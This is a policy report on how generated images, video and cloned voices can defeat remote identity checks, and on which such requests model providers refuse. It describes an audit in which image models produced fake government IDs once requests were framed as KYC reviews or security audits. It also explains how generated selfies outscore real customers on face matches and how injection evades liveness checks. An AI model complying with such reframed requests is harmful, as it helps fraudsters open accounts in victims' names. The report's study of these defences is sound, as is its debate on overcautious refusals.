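# What Generative Model Providers Should Refuse When Requests Target Identity Verification

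## How do remote identity checks work, and where can generated media enter them?

Remote identity verification means checking that a person is who they claim to be without meeting them. Banks, cryptocurrency exchanges, employers and age-restricted websites do this, usually by having the person photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Banks and similar firms have a legal duty, known as "know your customer" (KYC), to establish who their customers are. Identity fraud accounted for around 1.75 million of the 4.6 million suspicious activity reports that such firms filed with the US Financial Crimes Enforcement Network in fiscal year 2023, according to *IDSPACE* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making test documents for verification software.

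Most of the evidence in these checks consists of pictures, video and sound. Generative models, which produce new media in response to a request, can now imitate all three. The companies that develop or host these models (providers) write the rules for their use and can refuse a request, either before generating anything or by blocking the finished output. Which refusals make sense depends on the checks, because a fake passport page and a cloned voice defeat different ones, and no generated picture can defeat some of them.

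### Opening an account from a phone

A bank's phone app might ask someone applying for an account to photograph a passport, driving licence or residence permit. Software then locates the document in the picture, identifies its type and reads the printed name, date of birth, document number and expiry date. It also looks for signs of tampering, such as a typeface that the issuing country does not use or fields that contradict each other.

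Inspecting a photograph of a document is a fairly weak test. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026), a survey of document forgery and its detection, tested publicly available AI models as forgery detectors on synthetic ID cards that the models had not seen. Even the strongest model accepted more than a quarter of the fakes, at settings meant to favour security. Commercial products may do better, since their makers can tune them on real customer traffic. But the survey also lists real cases of generated documents passing automated KYC checks, including documents from OnlyFake, an underground site that sold fake passports and licences for about $15 each.

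Next the applicant takes a selfie. The firm compares it with the photographed document to validate both the document and the applicant's details, according to *FantasyID* (2025), which introduces a dataset of genuine and forged ID cards. This comparison of two faces is called the face match. A liveness check runs alongside it to test whether a live person, rather than a picture or recording, is in front of the camera.

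Some firms then also read the document's chip or search a database. Many passports and some identity cards contain a chip that a suitable phone can read. It holds the printed details and the portrait, with a cryptographic signature from the issuing state. Das and colleagues rate chips as resistant to visual forgery, because a convincing image of a document does not include a valid signature. They also note that chip checks need a compatible reader, are vulnerable to some relay attacks and do not suit many remote workflows. In a database check, the firm searches for the name, birth date or document number in a government register or credit file. A match establishes that the identity exists, but not that it belongs to the applicant.

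The last step is human review, for cases where the software is unsure or the firm's rules require a person to decide. Reviewers can notice an implausible story or a pattern across applications, but they can no longer reliably spot fakes by eye. According to the University at Buffalo's *Prof. Siwei Lyu on the Future of Deepfakes*, AI can now create faces and voices that even trained observers often cannot tell from real ones. Lyu (2025), who directs a media forensics laboratory there, expects defence to depend less on human judgment and more on forensic software and signed records of where a file came from. His laboratory builds such software, so this forecast is partly a case for its own work, though the claim about human perception does not depend on that.

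### Telephones, interviews and age gates

A bank that authenticates customers by voice stores a sample of each customer's speech and compares later callers with it, much as a face match compares a selfie with a portrait. An attacker can target this comparison with a cloned voice, which is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. A cloned voice can also fool a human agent who knows the customer or judges callers by how they sound. At a 2025 panel covered by the trade news site Biometric Update, Blair Cohen, chief executive of the verification company AuthenticID, demonstrated that three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice effectively. Cohen sells defences against such attacks, and a clone that fools an audience may not fool a voice-matching system, but three seconds of almost anyone's speech is easy to obtain.

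Employers who hire remotely often rely on a video interview, which also serves as an informal identity check. The interviewer sees a face, hears a voice and assumes the same person will turn up for work. *The DeepSpeak Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026) gives impostor hiring as an example of the high-stakes video-call attacks that create a need for new forensic data.

Facial age checks use software to estimate a person's age from a selfie without establishing their identity, and the site admits anyone who appears old enough. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age checks on adult websites in Europe, found that ten of the fifteen verification providers offered this method. Because the selfie isn't matched to a document, any adult face will work, including a generated one that belongs to no real person.

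### What a face match proves

Ping Identity's product documentation, *PingOne Verify and face verification*, describes software that finds the face on a government document, compares it with a live selfie and returns a confidence score for how likely they are to match. Such systems typically use a neural network to turn each face into a long list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The score measures this similarity, and the firm accepts any score at or above a threshold it chooses.

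Take a scale from 0 to 100 and a bank that accepts at 80. The scores below are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

| Selfie submitted | Score | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 92 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True holder, six years after the document photo | 88 | Accept | Reject |
| Stranger holding the stolen document | 31 | Reject | Reject |
| Image generated from the document portrait | 95 | Accept | Accept |

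The face match correctly rejects the stranger, but in the last row the generated selfie scores higher than the real customer. This can easily happen because the customer has aged, changed hairstyle and stood under a kitchen light, while the generated image takes its features from the same portrait that the software compares it with. A bad generator would score lower. But whenever the fake scores at least as high as the customer, any threshold that accepts the customer also accepts the fake, and raising the threshold to 92 would reject the customer while still accepting the fake.

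The bank learns from a face match only that two images show the same face. The score depends only on the images, so it would be the same whether the second was just taken by a camera, copied from a social media account or generated by a model. This gap predates generative AI. Firms added liveness checks because a printed photograph of the ID holder would also score well.

Liveness checks take two broad forms. An active check asks the person to do something on the spot, such as turn their head in a direction that the app picks at random. A passive check uses software to look for traces of paper, a screen or a mask in ordinary footage; NIST (2023), the US standards agency, measured the accuracy of such software on ordinary two-dimensional images. Either form stops a still picture of the holder more often than a face match does. A live face swap is harder to catch, because a real person is turning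 their head and the software changes only whose face appears. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, says these attacks all aim to break the assumption that "what you see is who is there".

### How the fake reaches the checker

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something false to a real camera or microphone, such as a mask, a printed card, or a video playing on another screen. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds false images or sound into the verification software in place of the real signal. Many liveness checks look for the physical traces of a presentation attack, and injected footage may have none because no one filmed a screen to make it. Using data from the vendor Entrust, the Biometrics Institute (2026) argues that attacks increasingly succeed because of the technical route the media takes into the system.

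Verification products therefore treat injection detection as a separate task and examine the device and the data stream as well as the face. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that two European technical specifications, CEN/TS 18099 and ETSI TS 119 461, also emphasise injection detection. The paper looks for further evidence of an attack in how a phone moves while its owner takes the selfie. Injection detection does not catch a forger who prints a false document and photographs it with the genuine app on a genuine phone, because, as Xie and colleagues point out, the resulting image passes every test of the capture process. Only inspecting the document itself, or checking it against a chip or register, could reveal the forgery.

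Vendors use the word "deepfake" differently, which blurs these distinctions. Persona (2026), a large verification company, applies it to manipulated media of a real person and tends to class wholly generated faces separately. Shufti, another verification company, counts wholly generated faces as deepfake fraud. In its 2025 figures, as ASIS International reported them, such faces made up 42.3% of the total, live video deepfakes 28.1%, face swaps 17.6% and generated documents 11.9%. Shufti defines face swaps as happening in real time, which sounds much like live video deepfakes, so the split between those two categories probably means little.

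In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud. *Beyond ‘deepfake’* (Singal, 2026) presented it as a common industry language for describing selfie fraud. Persona's *Research* page pairs the taxonomy with a dataset and links both to the attacks the company sees every day. A shared vocabulary would at least let outsiders compare different vendors' numbers, which they mostly cannot do now.

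Persona's *2026 H1 selfie fraud report* (2026) separates what the selfie contains from how it was delivered. Persona took just over 27 million selfies that had failed its liveness checks in early 2026 for reasons related to fraud, and sorted them:

| | No AI content | AI content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

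Roughly three quarters of the failed selfies contained no AI content, and the share was about the same for both routes. Among injected selfies, footage of real people outnumbered AI selfies by 2.9 to 1 (Persona's summary rounds this up to "over three times"). Persona says many of those videos come from people whom fraudsters tricked into sharing a selfie, or paid without fully explaining its purpose. In early 2025, the company reported marketplaces selling packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12.

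Persona counts only the attempts it caught, so its figures exclude any AI selfie good enough to pass, and the real AI share could be higher. It also counts attempts rather than people. Coco Tang, one of its product architects, describes rings that use bots or AI to launch hundreds of thousands of crude attacks, which would inflate the AI share relative to the number of people involved. Persona also treats every failed check in the set as fraud, although its customers set their thresholds differently. Even with these caveats, much selfie fraud uses no generative model, and refusals by providers could not affect that part.

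### Stolen identities and invented ones

The US government's *Identity Fraud Detection Playbook* describes identity fraud against federal systems as the use of either a stolen identity or a fake one. A fraudster using a stolen identity has a real name and number, and perhaps the real document, so the database lookup succeeds, but they still have to match the victim's face. A fraudster who invents an identity can use any face but has no existing record to support the name.

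Generated media can depict invented people with a consistent appearance. *When AI Meets Wall Street* calls them "ghosts" and describes them as a way to open mule accounts, which criminals use to move money. Firms try to catch repeat applicants by comparing each new face with those of all existing customers, but this search finds no match if the applicant uses a new face for every account. Generated media also includes face morphs, which Persona (2025) defines as images that combine photographs of two or more people to show someone who does not exist but strongly resembles each of them.

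The difference between stolen and invented identities matters to providers because many rules about generated media concern likeness, meaning a recognisable image or voice of a real person. Those rules can apply to stolen identities, but not to a generated passport with an invented name and face.

Fraudsters can also use identity muling, which needs no fake media. Real people willingly lend their identity or complete the verification on a fraudster's behalf, so the document is genuine, the face matches and the person is alive and present. Persona argues in a January 2026 white paper that fraudsters increasingly turn to muling as detection of deepfakes and synthetic identities improves.

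### Which generated media addresses which check

| Generated media | Check it addresses |
| --- | --- |
| Document image | Document inspection and the reading of data fields |
| Portrait for a document | The reference side of the face match |
| Selfie | The face match; age estimation by face |
| Liveness video | The liveness check, usually together with the face match |
| Live face swap | Face match and liveness at once; video interviews |
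| Cloned voice | Voice authentication by telephone; the audio of a video interview |

The chip check and the database lookup do not appear in the right-hand column because a generated image carries no valid signature from a passport office and cannot add a person to a register.

The document image deserves more attention than it gets in the debate about deepfakes. A fraudster who puts their own photograph on a forged licence can sit in front of the camera as themselves, and the face match and liveness check will both correctly succeed. The fraud is then caught only if someone notices that the document is false. Without a chip check or a register lookup, they have to judge that from a photograph of the document.

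Real attacks often combine several items from the table. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes attackers using stolen or generated documents, face-swap media and camera injection together to defeat live verification. If the pieces come from different tools, each provider sees only one request, perhaps for a plain portrait against a white background, and doesn't see the application where the output is used.

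### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a provider can do about this depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The provider can examine the wording of a request, any uploaded picture or recording, and the output before the user receives it. It can also review the account's earlier requests, close the account, add a hidden mark to the output file, and tighten its filters later if they fail to block misuse.

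Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where the developer does not see their requests. The developer therefore has to build in any safeguards before release, for instance by leaving identity documents out of the training data or by training the model to decline certain requests. A user with enough skill can often undo these safeguards by training the model further, and the developer cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded. Licence terms may forbid fraud, but people who don't care about licences can ignore them.

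Whether requests to a model can be checked depends more on how the model is run than on which company made it. A business that runs someone else's open-weight model on its own servers and sells access to it is also a provider, and it can apply every check that the maker of a closed model can. A fraudster who runs the same model on their own computer faces none of those checks. A refusal by a hosted service therefore stops the request on that service, but the user may still switch to another tool that does the same job, which is known as substitution.

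## What do provider rules and the law forbid today?

A provider's usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with its models. All the large providers ban fraud. Fewer mention forged documents, and hardly any mention identity verification.

The wording of a rule matters when a request involves an invented person. Suppose a fraudster makes up a woman and gives her a name, a birth date and an ID card with a generated portrait. When a bank's app asks for a selfie, the fraudster uploads the portrait to an image model and requests an ordinary phone photograph of the same woman. No real person's consent is at stake, and the output is only a picture of a face.

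### Four kinds of clause

The most common clause bans using a model for fraudulent purposes. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans frauds, scams and "other deceptive actions". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids generating content for fraudulent schemes, and took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models, and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans defrauding and scamming.

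The selfie breaks all four of these rules because the fraudster means to deceive a bank, but nothing in the request reveals that purpose. A novelist who wanted a picture of a character could send the same portrait with the same words. A ban based on purpose therefore covers the test case but gives the provider almost no help in spotting it.

The word a policy uses for the forbidden purpose also matters. Someone who uses a generated adult face to get past an age check is deceiving the site but may not be defrauding anyone. OpenAI's "deceit" and Google's "other deceptive actions" are broad enough to cover this. Read literally, they also cover an adult who is old enough for the site and uses a generated face only to avoid showing their own.

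A second kind of clause protects real people. OpenAI prohibits using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". SpaceXSI prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person". Voice companies have similar rules. Inworld AI bans impersonating a person or organisation without consent or legal right. LANDR's *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services* bans replicating someone's voice without consent to take unauthorised action on their behalf.

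Likeness clauses do not cover the test case, because the woman in it is invented. Those that depend on consent also do not cover some identity muling. A mule who agrees to let someone generate selfies of them has consented, so OpenAI would have to rely on its fraud clause instead. Google bans impersonating an individual, "living or dead", without explicit disclosure and in order to deceive. That rule does not cover the invented woman either, but the mule's consent would be no excuse under it.

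Anthropic and SpaceXSI also ban forged documents specifically. Anthropic forbids users to create, buy or sell falsified documents, such as fake IDs, licences, government documents and employment records. SpaceXSI bans forging or fabricating "documents, records, identities, credentials, signatures", among other things. OpenAI and Google don't name forged documents, but their bans on fraud and illegal activity would cover most of them. The omission doesn't imply permission. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google announced a rewrite that spelled out examples such as phishing but added no new policies.

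A ban on certain outputs is much easier to apply than a ban on certain purposes, because a driving licence is recognisable whatever the user wants it for. In the test case, an output ban covers the ID card but not the selfie, which isn't a document. Only SpaceXSI's wording arguably covers both, because making a selfie to support an invented person could count as part of fabricating an "identity". But an image filter can't detect that purpose any more easily than it can detect fraud.

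The rarest kind of clause is one that explicitly bans defeating identity verification. It would fit the test case best because it would cover the selfie as well as the card and wouldn't require a real victim or a financial loss. Anthropic comes close with two rules. One forbids bypassing security controls "such as authentication systems" without authorisation, and the other forbids circumventing the guardrails or terms of other platforms. Whether the first covers a bank's selfie check is debatable, because security engineers usually distinguish authentication (confirming that a returning user is the account holder) from establishing who a new customer is. The second more clearly covers it, since a bank's terms are unlikely to let applicants submit someone else's face. LANDR mentions voice verification, but only the check that protects its own product.

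Here is how the policies compare. "Not named" means that a company would have to rely on a more general clause.

| Provider | Fraud or deceit | Real person's likeness | Forged documents | Defeating identity checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Banned | Banned without consent, where it could confuse authenticity | Not named | Not named |
| Google | Banned | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Not named | Not named |
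| Anthropic | Banned | Impersonation banned if meant to mislead | Banned, with fake IDs as an example | Partly, through "authentication systems" and other platforms' terms |
| SpaceXSI | Banned | Deceptive impersonation banned | Banned, along with fabricated "identities" | Not named |
| LANDR | Banned | Voice replication banned without consent | Not named | Only its own voice check |

One Google rule doesn't fit any of these columns. It bans misrepresenting where generated content came from "by claiming it was created solely by a human", in order to deceive. Passing off a generated selfie as a camera photograph to a bank is close to this, but the wording seems better suited to essays and artworks, and uploading a selfie is hardly a claim of human authorship.

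### The ElevenLabs clause

The clearest reference to identity verification comes from ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company. In May 2026, the policy-monitoring service ConductAtlas recorded an ElevenLabs clause against simulating another person's voice "for unauthorized financial gain or to circumvent identity verification systems". The clause's status is doubtful because ConductAtlas' accounts of what changed on 21 May conflict. *Fraud and Impersonation Prohibition* attributes the clause to a "Usage Policy" and dates the words on identity verification to 21 May. *Change record* (2026) gives the terms-of-service page as the source of that same document and lists only a navigation-menu change on that date.

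ElevenLabs has since issued a newer document, its *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), last updated on 9 October. The May wording is not good evidence of what that policy contains and should not be quoted as the company's current rule.

The May clause refers to identity verification only in connection with "the voice of another person". That wording would not cover a synthetic voice for an invented caller, so ElevenLabs would have to rely on the same sentence's general ban on deceiving or defrauding others. To cover invented identities, a company would need to ban defeating identity checks, regardless of whose face or voice the user submits.

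Under its October policy, ElevenLabs also treats an attempted violation as a violation even if the attempt fails, so a user whose request the software blocks can still lose the account. When ElevenLabs reviews a possible violation, it considers the purpose of the content and the surrounding circumstances. A human investigator looking at an account after a complaint is better suited to this than a filter with a second to decide.

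### A rule for users is not a promise to refuse

All these policies restrict what customers may do, but none of the clauses above commits the company to building a model that declines the request. If a user breaks the rules and gets the picture anyway, the provider's remedy is to act against the account. Google, for example, looks for violations with automated systems and human reviewers, and may respond to repeated violations by restricting a user's access to its AI products or their whole Google account. This penalty is much less serious for a fraudster who has just opened an account than for someone with ten years of email in theirs.

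LANDR is unusually open about the gap between what its policy prohibits and what it enforces. It reserves enforcement to its own discretion and disclaims any "reasonable expectation" that its services won't contain prohibited material. Anthropic tells users that a blocked output does not in itself indicate a violation. A model may also refuse something the policy allows, either by mistake or because the provider left a safety margin.

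Policies influence what models refuse through training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, found that many developers describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer, as a way to make policy violations less likely. This does not guarantee that a model will refuse a prohibited request. Developers also have to turn each written rule into examples of requests and good answers, and the people writing those examples must use far more judgment for a rule against "deceit" than for a rule against fake IDs.

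Providers also make statements about what their products do. On its *Safety* page, ElevenLabs says it blocks the cloning of celebrity and other "high risk" voices, and that customers must pass a technological check before using its professional cloning tool. An outsider can test the first claim by trying to clone a celebrity's voice. The company concedes on the same page that safeguards will sometimes block good users or fail to catch malicious ones. For image models, the nearest equivalent would be a published commitment not to output a realistic identity document, which testers could check. The results of such tests appear later in this report.

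Some people have a good reason to ask for fake identity evidence, so the written exceptions to these rules matter too. Anthropic exempts security testing from its rules on computer systems if the user owns the system or has the owner's authorisation, so a bank that tests its own selfie check would not be breaking the rule on authentication systems. The exemption doesn't obviously extend to the ban on falsified documents, which is in a different part of the policy. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harms. OpenAI can grant exceptions to named partners case by case.

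### US law on false identity documents

The main US federal statute on identification document fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1028, makes it a crime to produce a false identification document "knowingly and without lawful authority". The statute defines a false identification document as one of a type commonly accepted as identification that either appears to come from a government but doesn't, or has been altered to deceive. The definition doesn't require the named person to exist, so an ID card for an invented woman qualifies.

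Prosecutors can prove this offence without showing an intent to defraud, as long as the defendant knew what they were producing and had no authority to produce it. Read literally, the offence might cover making a very convincing film prop. Other offences in the same statute require a further intent. For example, one provision makes it a crime to possess five or more false documents only if the holder intends to use or transfer them unlawfully.

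The statute also covers tools. Congress widened the definition of a "document-making implement" in 2000, and it now includes templates, computer files and software that are "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents or other such implements. Producing, transferring or possessing an implement is a crime if the person intends someone to use it to make a false document. The maximum sentence is generally 15 years, the same as for producing a false driving licence.

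This definition separates some products that look technically similar. A layered image file of a state driving licence, with blank fields for the name and photograph, is plainly a template. A general image model isn't an implement, because nobody configured it specifically for identity documents and people mostly use it for other things. If someone trains that model further on thousands of licences and sells the result to people who want fake ones, the new version probably is an implement, as is a small add-on file that does the same job. The statute's definition of "transfer" includes placing an implement online where others can get it, so a website that hosts user-made add-ons for image models is more likely to fall under the statute than the company that made the underlying model. The requirement of intent still protects a host that doesn't know what a file is for.

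The selfie in the test case mostly falls outside these rules because it is neither an identification document nor a tool for making one. The statute's separate identity theft offence covers biometric data, but only as a "means of identification of another person". In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), a case about the related crime of aggravated identity theft, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show the defendant knew the identification belonged to a real person. The woman in the selfie is invented, so prosecutors would have no such person to identify.

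A fraudster who submits a generated selfie to obtain money from a bank can still face charges of wire fraud or bank fraud, which apply to the scheme whatever image it uses. Much like the usage policies, the law has specific rules against forged cards and others that protect real people, but only its general ban on fraud covers a generated face that matches no real person.

### The UK comparison

British law treats the forged card similarly. The Identity Documents Act 2010 makes it an offence to possess a false passport, immigration document or driving licence with the intention that someone will use it to establish personal information about a person. The Act also covers equipment that the holder knows is "specially designed or adapted" for making false identity documents, along with any software used with it. Both offences carry up to ten years in prison. A lesser offence, with a maximum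 of two years, applies to people who have such documents or equipment without a reasonable excuse, even if prosecutors can't prove what they intended.

UK law treats the selfie differently. The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, makes it a crime to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed for use in fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. The Act defines "article" to include data held in electronic form. Someone who generates the selfie to defraud a bank, whether or not the face belongs to a real person, has therefore probably committed an offence as soon as the file exists.

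Fraud under the Act involves an intention to gain money or property, or to cause someone else a loss or the risk of one. An adult who uses a generated face only to avoid showing their own to an age-restricted site would normally have no such intention. So the Act is narrower than OpenAI's ban on "deceit", and a provider that refuses every attempt to deceive an age check restricts its users more than this law does.

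### The Federal Trade Commission's impersonation rule

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024. The rule applies to impersonation by any method, although ConductAtlas calls it an "AI impersonation rule". It prohibits falsely posing as a government body or a business, or misrepresenting an affiliation with one, in a way that is material and affects commerce. It lets the FTC seek civil penalties and refunds for victims.

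A scammer who uses a cloned voice to pose as a bank's fraud department breaks this rule. On any natural reading, the rule does not cover the applicant with the invented identity or someone who clones a customer's voice to get past the bank's telephone check, because both are posing as private individuals.

In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals. It also proposed making companies liable for providing goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, others will use for unlawful impersonation. The second proposal would have mattered a great deal to voice-cloning and image companies. "Reason to know" is an objective test, so a company could be liable if it should have inferred the unlawful use from warning signs, even if nobody there did. Both were still proposals in 2025.

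### Could a general-purpose provider be liable?

A provider whose model outputs a fake driving licence has, in a physical sense, produced one, because its computers made the file. Section 1028 also requires that it did so "knowingly". The statute was written long before generative models, with a person in mind who understands what they are making. If software generated the image and no employee saw the request, a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company knew about that document. Knowing that some users are probably making fake IDs may not be enough.

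The tools provision fits even less well, because a general model is not "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents, and the provider would also have to intend it for that use. A company could lose this protection if, for instance, it offered a preset for realistic passports and advertised that they pass verification.

Prosecutors could instead argue that the provider aided and abetted its user. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court required an accomplice to intend to help with the crime and to know about it in advance. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case under an anti-terrorism law, the court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by knowing that the group behind it used their services and failing to remove the group. An image provider would rely heavily on that reasoning, but the argument that it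 only failed to stop its users is weaker for a company whose model draws a fake licence than for one that carries other people's posts. Even so, both cases require much more than awareness that misuse happens.

Under *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company counts as knowing a fact if it believes the fact is highly likely to be true and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider whose filter often fails is far from meeting this test, but one that responds to repeated reports of an account selling passports by switching off that account's logs would come close to meeting it.

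UK prosecutors could also use the Serious Crime Act 2007, which covers someone who does an act capable of assisting an offence, believing that the offence will be committed and that the act will assist it. A defendant who acted reasonably in the circumstances has a defence. Liability would again depend on what the provider believed about a particular user, and a provider with sensible safeguards would have a good argument that it acted reasonably.

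In some US civil cases, providers have another defense in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from many claims over information that someone else provided. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law. Whether it covers generated images is also contested, since the user supplies a sentence or a reference photograph and the provider's model supplies nearly everything in the picture.

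The FTC has tried a broader theory once against an AI writing service. In 2024, it accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its tool could generate detailed product reviews with no basis in the customer's experience. Rytr settled. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and in December 2025 the commission, under new leadership, set the order aside. The case concerned fake reviews, not identity documents, but the reversal suggests that the current commission would be reluctant to pursue a general-purpose tool merely because some customers could misuse it.

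A provider that bans fraud, runs reasonable filters and acts on reports therefore seems to face little risk of liability when a user it knows nothing about generates a fake ID or a matching selfie. The risk rises sharply once the company knows what a specific customer is doing. If its reviewers see an account generate one licence after another with the same face and different names, and leave it open because it pays well, the company can no longer claim it didn't know.

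## Which image requests should be refused, and which should be answered?

A provider whose policy bans fraud still has to decide what its image model does when someone asks for a driving licence, a touched-up passport photo or a selfie. The decision could depend on the kind of picture, what it could help someone fake, or clear signs of harm, and each approach has serious defenders.

### Three positions

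AI or Not makes the case for refusing a whole type of output in *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026), a press release about its audit of commercial image models. Every model, including those that had refused the plain version of the request, produced fake IDs once the testers described it as a KYC review, a compliance evaluation or a security audit. AI or Not blames filters that judge intent from a request's wording instead of refusing the output type. On this view, which I'll call the output rule, a model should never draw a realistic government ID, whatever reason the user gives.

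I think the core of this argument is right. Anyone can type a claim of authority, and a fraudster has at least as much reason to do so as an honest auditor. If the filter ignores the stated reason, users gain nothing by lying about it. Outsiders can also test the rule by requesting a passport image and seeing whether they get one. AI or Not sells software that detects AI-generated media, so it benefits from alarm about fake IDs, but readers can check this reasoning themselves.

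Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of the risks from image generators, focus instead on what a picture could be used for. They want providers to scrutinise requests for images suited to proving identity, authorising a transaction or serving as evidence. They think a safety review should assess whether the output could support a "consequential deception", while leaving room for creative and teaching work that is "clearly framed". They point out that a portrait can show a fictional character or purport to show an account holder, and that a document image can be a draft or a fake payment record. This test can cover a selfie, which no list of forbidden documents would include, and can allow a passport from an imaginary kingdom.

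The weak point is the phrase "clearly framed". If the user's explanation counts as framing, the test fails in the way AI or Not's testers demonstrated. The test works much better if the framing must be visible in the picture, for example as an impossible issuer or a cartoon style, and I apply it that way below. Wu and colleagues also recommend targeted blocks on document forgery, so they are closer to AI or Not on real IDs than their general principle suggests.

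Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI when ChatGPT gained its built-in image generator, argues for narrow refusals. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025) describes a move from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to preventing real-world harm. Jang argues that AI lab employees shouldn't decide what other people may create, and that people shouldn't have to justify small everyday benefits against hypothetical worst cases. The losses from refusing are also easy to overlook, because nobody sees what people would have made. In one of Jang's examples, an earlier model refused to make the person in a photo look heavier, which unintentionally implied that being heavy was offensive.

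OpenAI has used reasoning similar to that in Jang's post about forged paperwork, though the post doesn't discuss identity documents. When ChatGPT proved good at faking receipts in 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson suggested using them for "teaching people about financial literacy", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*. The Atlantic's *Deepfakes Are Coming for Your Bank Account* (2026) describes how its reporter used a newer OpenAI model to make more than 100 fraudulent images, including fake IDs and passports. OpenAI replied that its goal was to give users "as much creative freedom as possible" while still enforcing its usage policies.

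For identity checks, the narrow rule leaves most of the defence against fraud to the verifier. This is fairly reasonable, because a photograph of a document was weak evidence long before image models existed, and a bank that reads the document's chip or checks a register doesn't have to rely on the picture. Fraudsters can also use open-weight models that refuse nothing, and when they do, refusals by other models mostly hurt honest users.

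I disagree with the narrow rule mainly because of who is harmed. Jang mostly weighs a user's freedom against offence or misuse in general. In identity fraud, the victim is often someone who got nothing from the image model and whose name is on an account they never opened. Not all verifiers accept that preventing this is their job alone, either. A Chase spokesperson told The Atlantic that AI companies should strengthen their guardrails to "help stop these crimes at the source". Chase would like someone else to share the cost, but landlords and small websites can't read passport chips and have fewer ways to defend themselves.

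### Eight requests

This table applies the three positions to eight requests. AI or Not, Wu and colleagues, and Jang did not rule on most of these cases, so I inferred many of the entries from their arguments.

| Request | Output rule | Deception test | Narrow rule | Partial answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop one's own passport photo | Answer | Answer | Answer | Not needed |
| Retouch one's own passport photo | Answer | Answer, but don't change the face | Answer | Advice on retaking the photo |
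| Film prop from an invented country | Depends on how broadly it defines an ID | Answer | Answer | The invented issuer already is one |
| Marked specimen of a real ID | Refuse | Depends on how easily the mark comes off | Answer | A labelled diagram |
| Change the name or portrait on a real ID image | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Visible redaction |
| Selfie of the person in an uploaded ID portrait | Silent | Refuse | Answer, absent signs of fraud | A painting, or a repair of the original photo |
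| Person holding an ID and a handwritten code | Refuse | Refuse | Probably refuse | A line drawing |
| Synthetic IDs to train a fraud detector | Refuse | Refuse without vetting | Answer | Neither a mark nor an invented issuer works well |

### Passport photos

Requests to crop a passport photo are easy to allow, because almost anyone applying for a passport might make one, and refusing wouldn't stop a fraudster, who could crop a stolen portrait on any phone. The main danger is that a filter will refuse these requests because they contain the word "passport". A generative model may also redraw the whole picture and slightly change the face, so a provider should crop with ordinary software that leaves every remaining pixel unchanged.

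Often the best answer is that the user doesn't need to crop the photo before uploading it. Americans renewing a passport online can crop the photo inside the application, according to the U.S. State Department's *Uploading a Digital Photo*. The British government's *Get a passport photo* tells people who use their own device not to crop the photo, because the passport service will do it.

Retouching is harder to judge because the authorities' rules differ. The U.S. State Department rejects any photo that the applicant created or edited with AI. Its examples include a portrait with an unsuitable background and an AI-corrected version, which it rejects while conceding that it "may appear acceptable." Applicants may not even fix red-eye and have to take a new picture instead.

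Britain's public advice is stricter than its instructions to staff. The public page requires a photo to be "unaltered by computer software". But HM Passport Office's *Photo standards (accessible)* (2026), its guidance for passport examiners, lets them accept a photo with a background edited to remove shadows or marks. Examiners must also accept filters that change brightness or contrast, as long as the photo is still a true likeness and meets the other standards. They must reject a photo if the applicant has altered their hairline, removed blemishes or resized their features. New Zealand Passports similarly tells applicants not to use edits, filters or AI tools to change how they look.

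So all three countries object to changes to the face, while British examiners accept changes to the background and American ones don't. Changes to the face are a problem because facial recognition software compares the photo with the applicant's other pictures and later with the traveller at the border. HM Passport Office says it can't capture an accurate facial image from enhanced features.

Immigration New Zealand receives about 1,000 filtered or airbrushed photos a week, among roughly 20,000 visa requests, according to RNZ's *Altered clients' photos causing headaches for immigration advisers* (2025). RNZ's *Airbrushed visa photos causing Immigration NZ headaches* (2025) reports that the agency reminded people on social media that it did not want their "fairy godmother-filtered" version. The joke suggests that the agency attributes most of the retouching to vanity. A provider that treated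 every request to retouch a visa photo as suspected fraud would insult many ordinary applicants.

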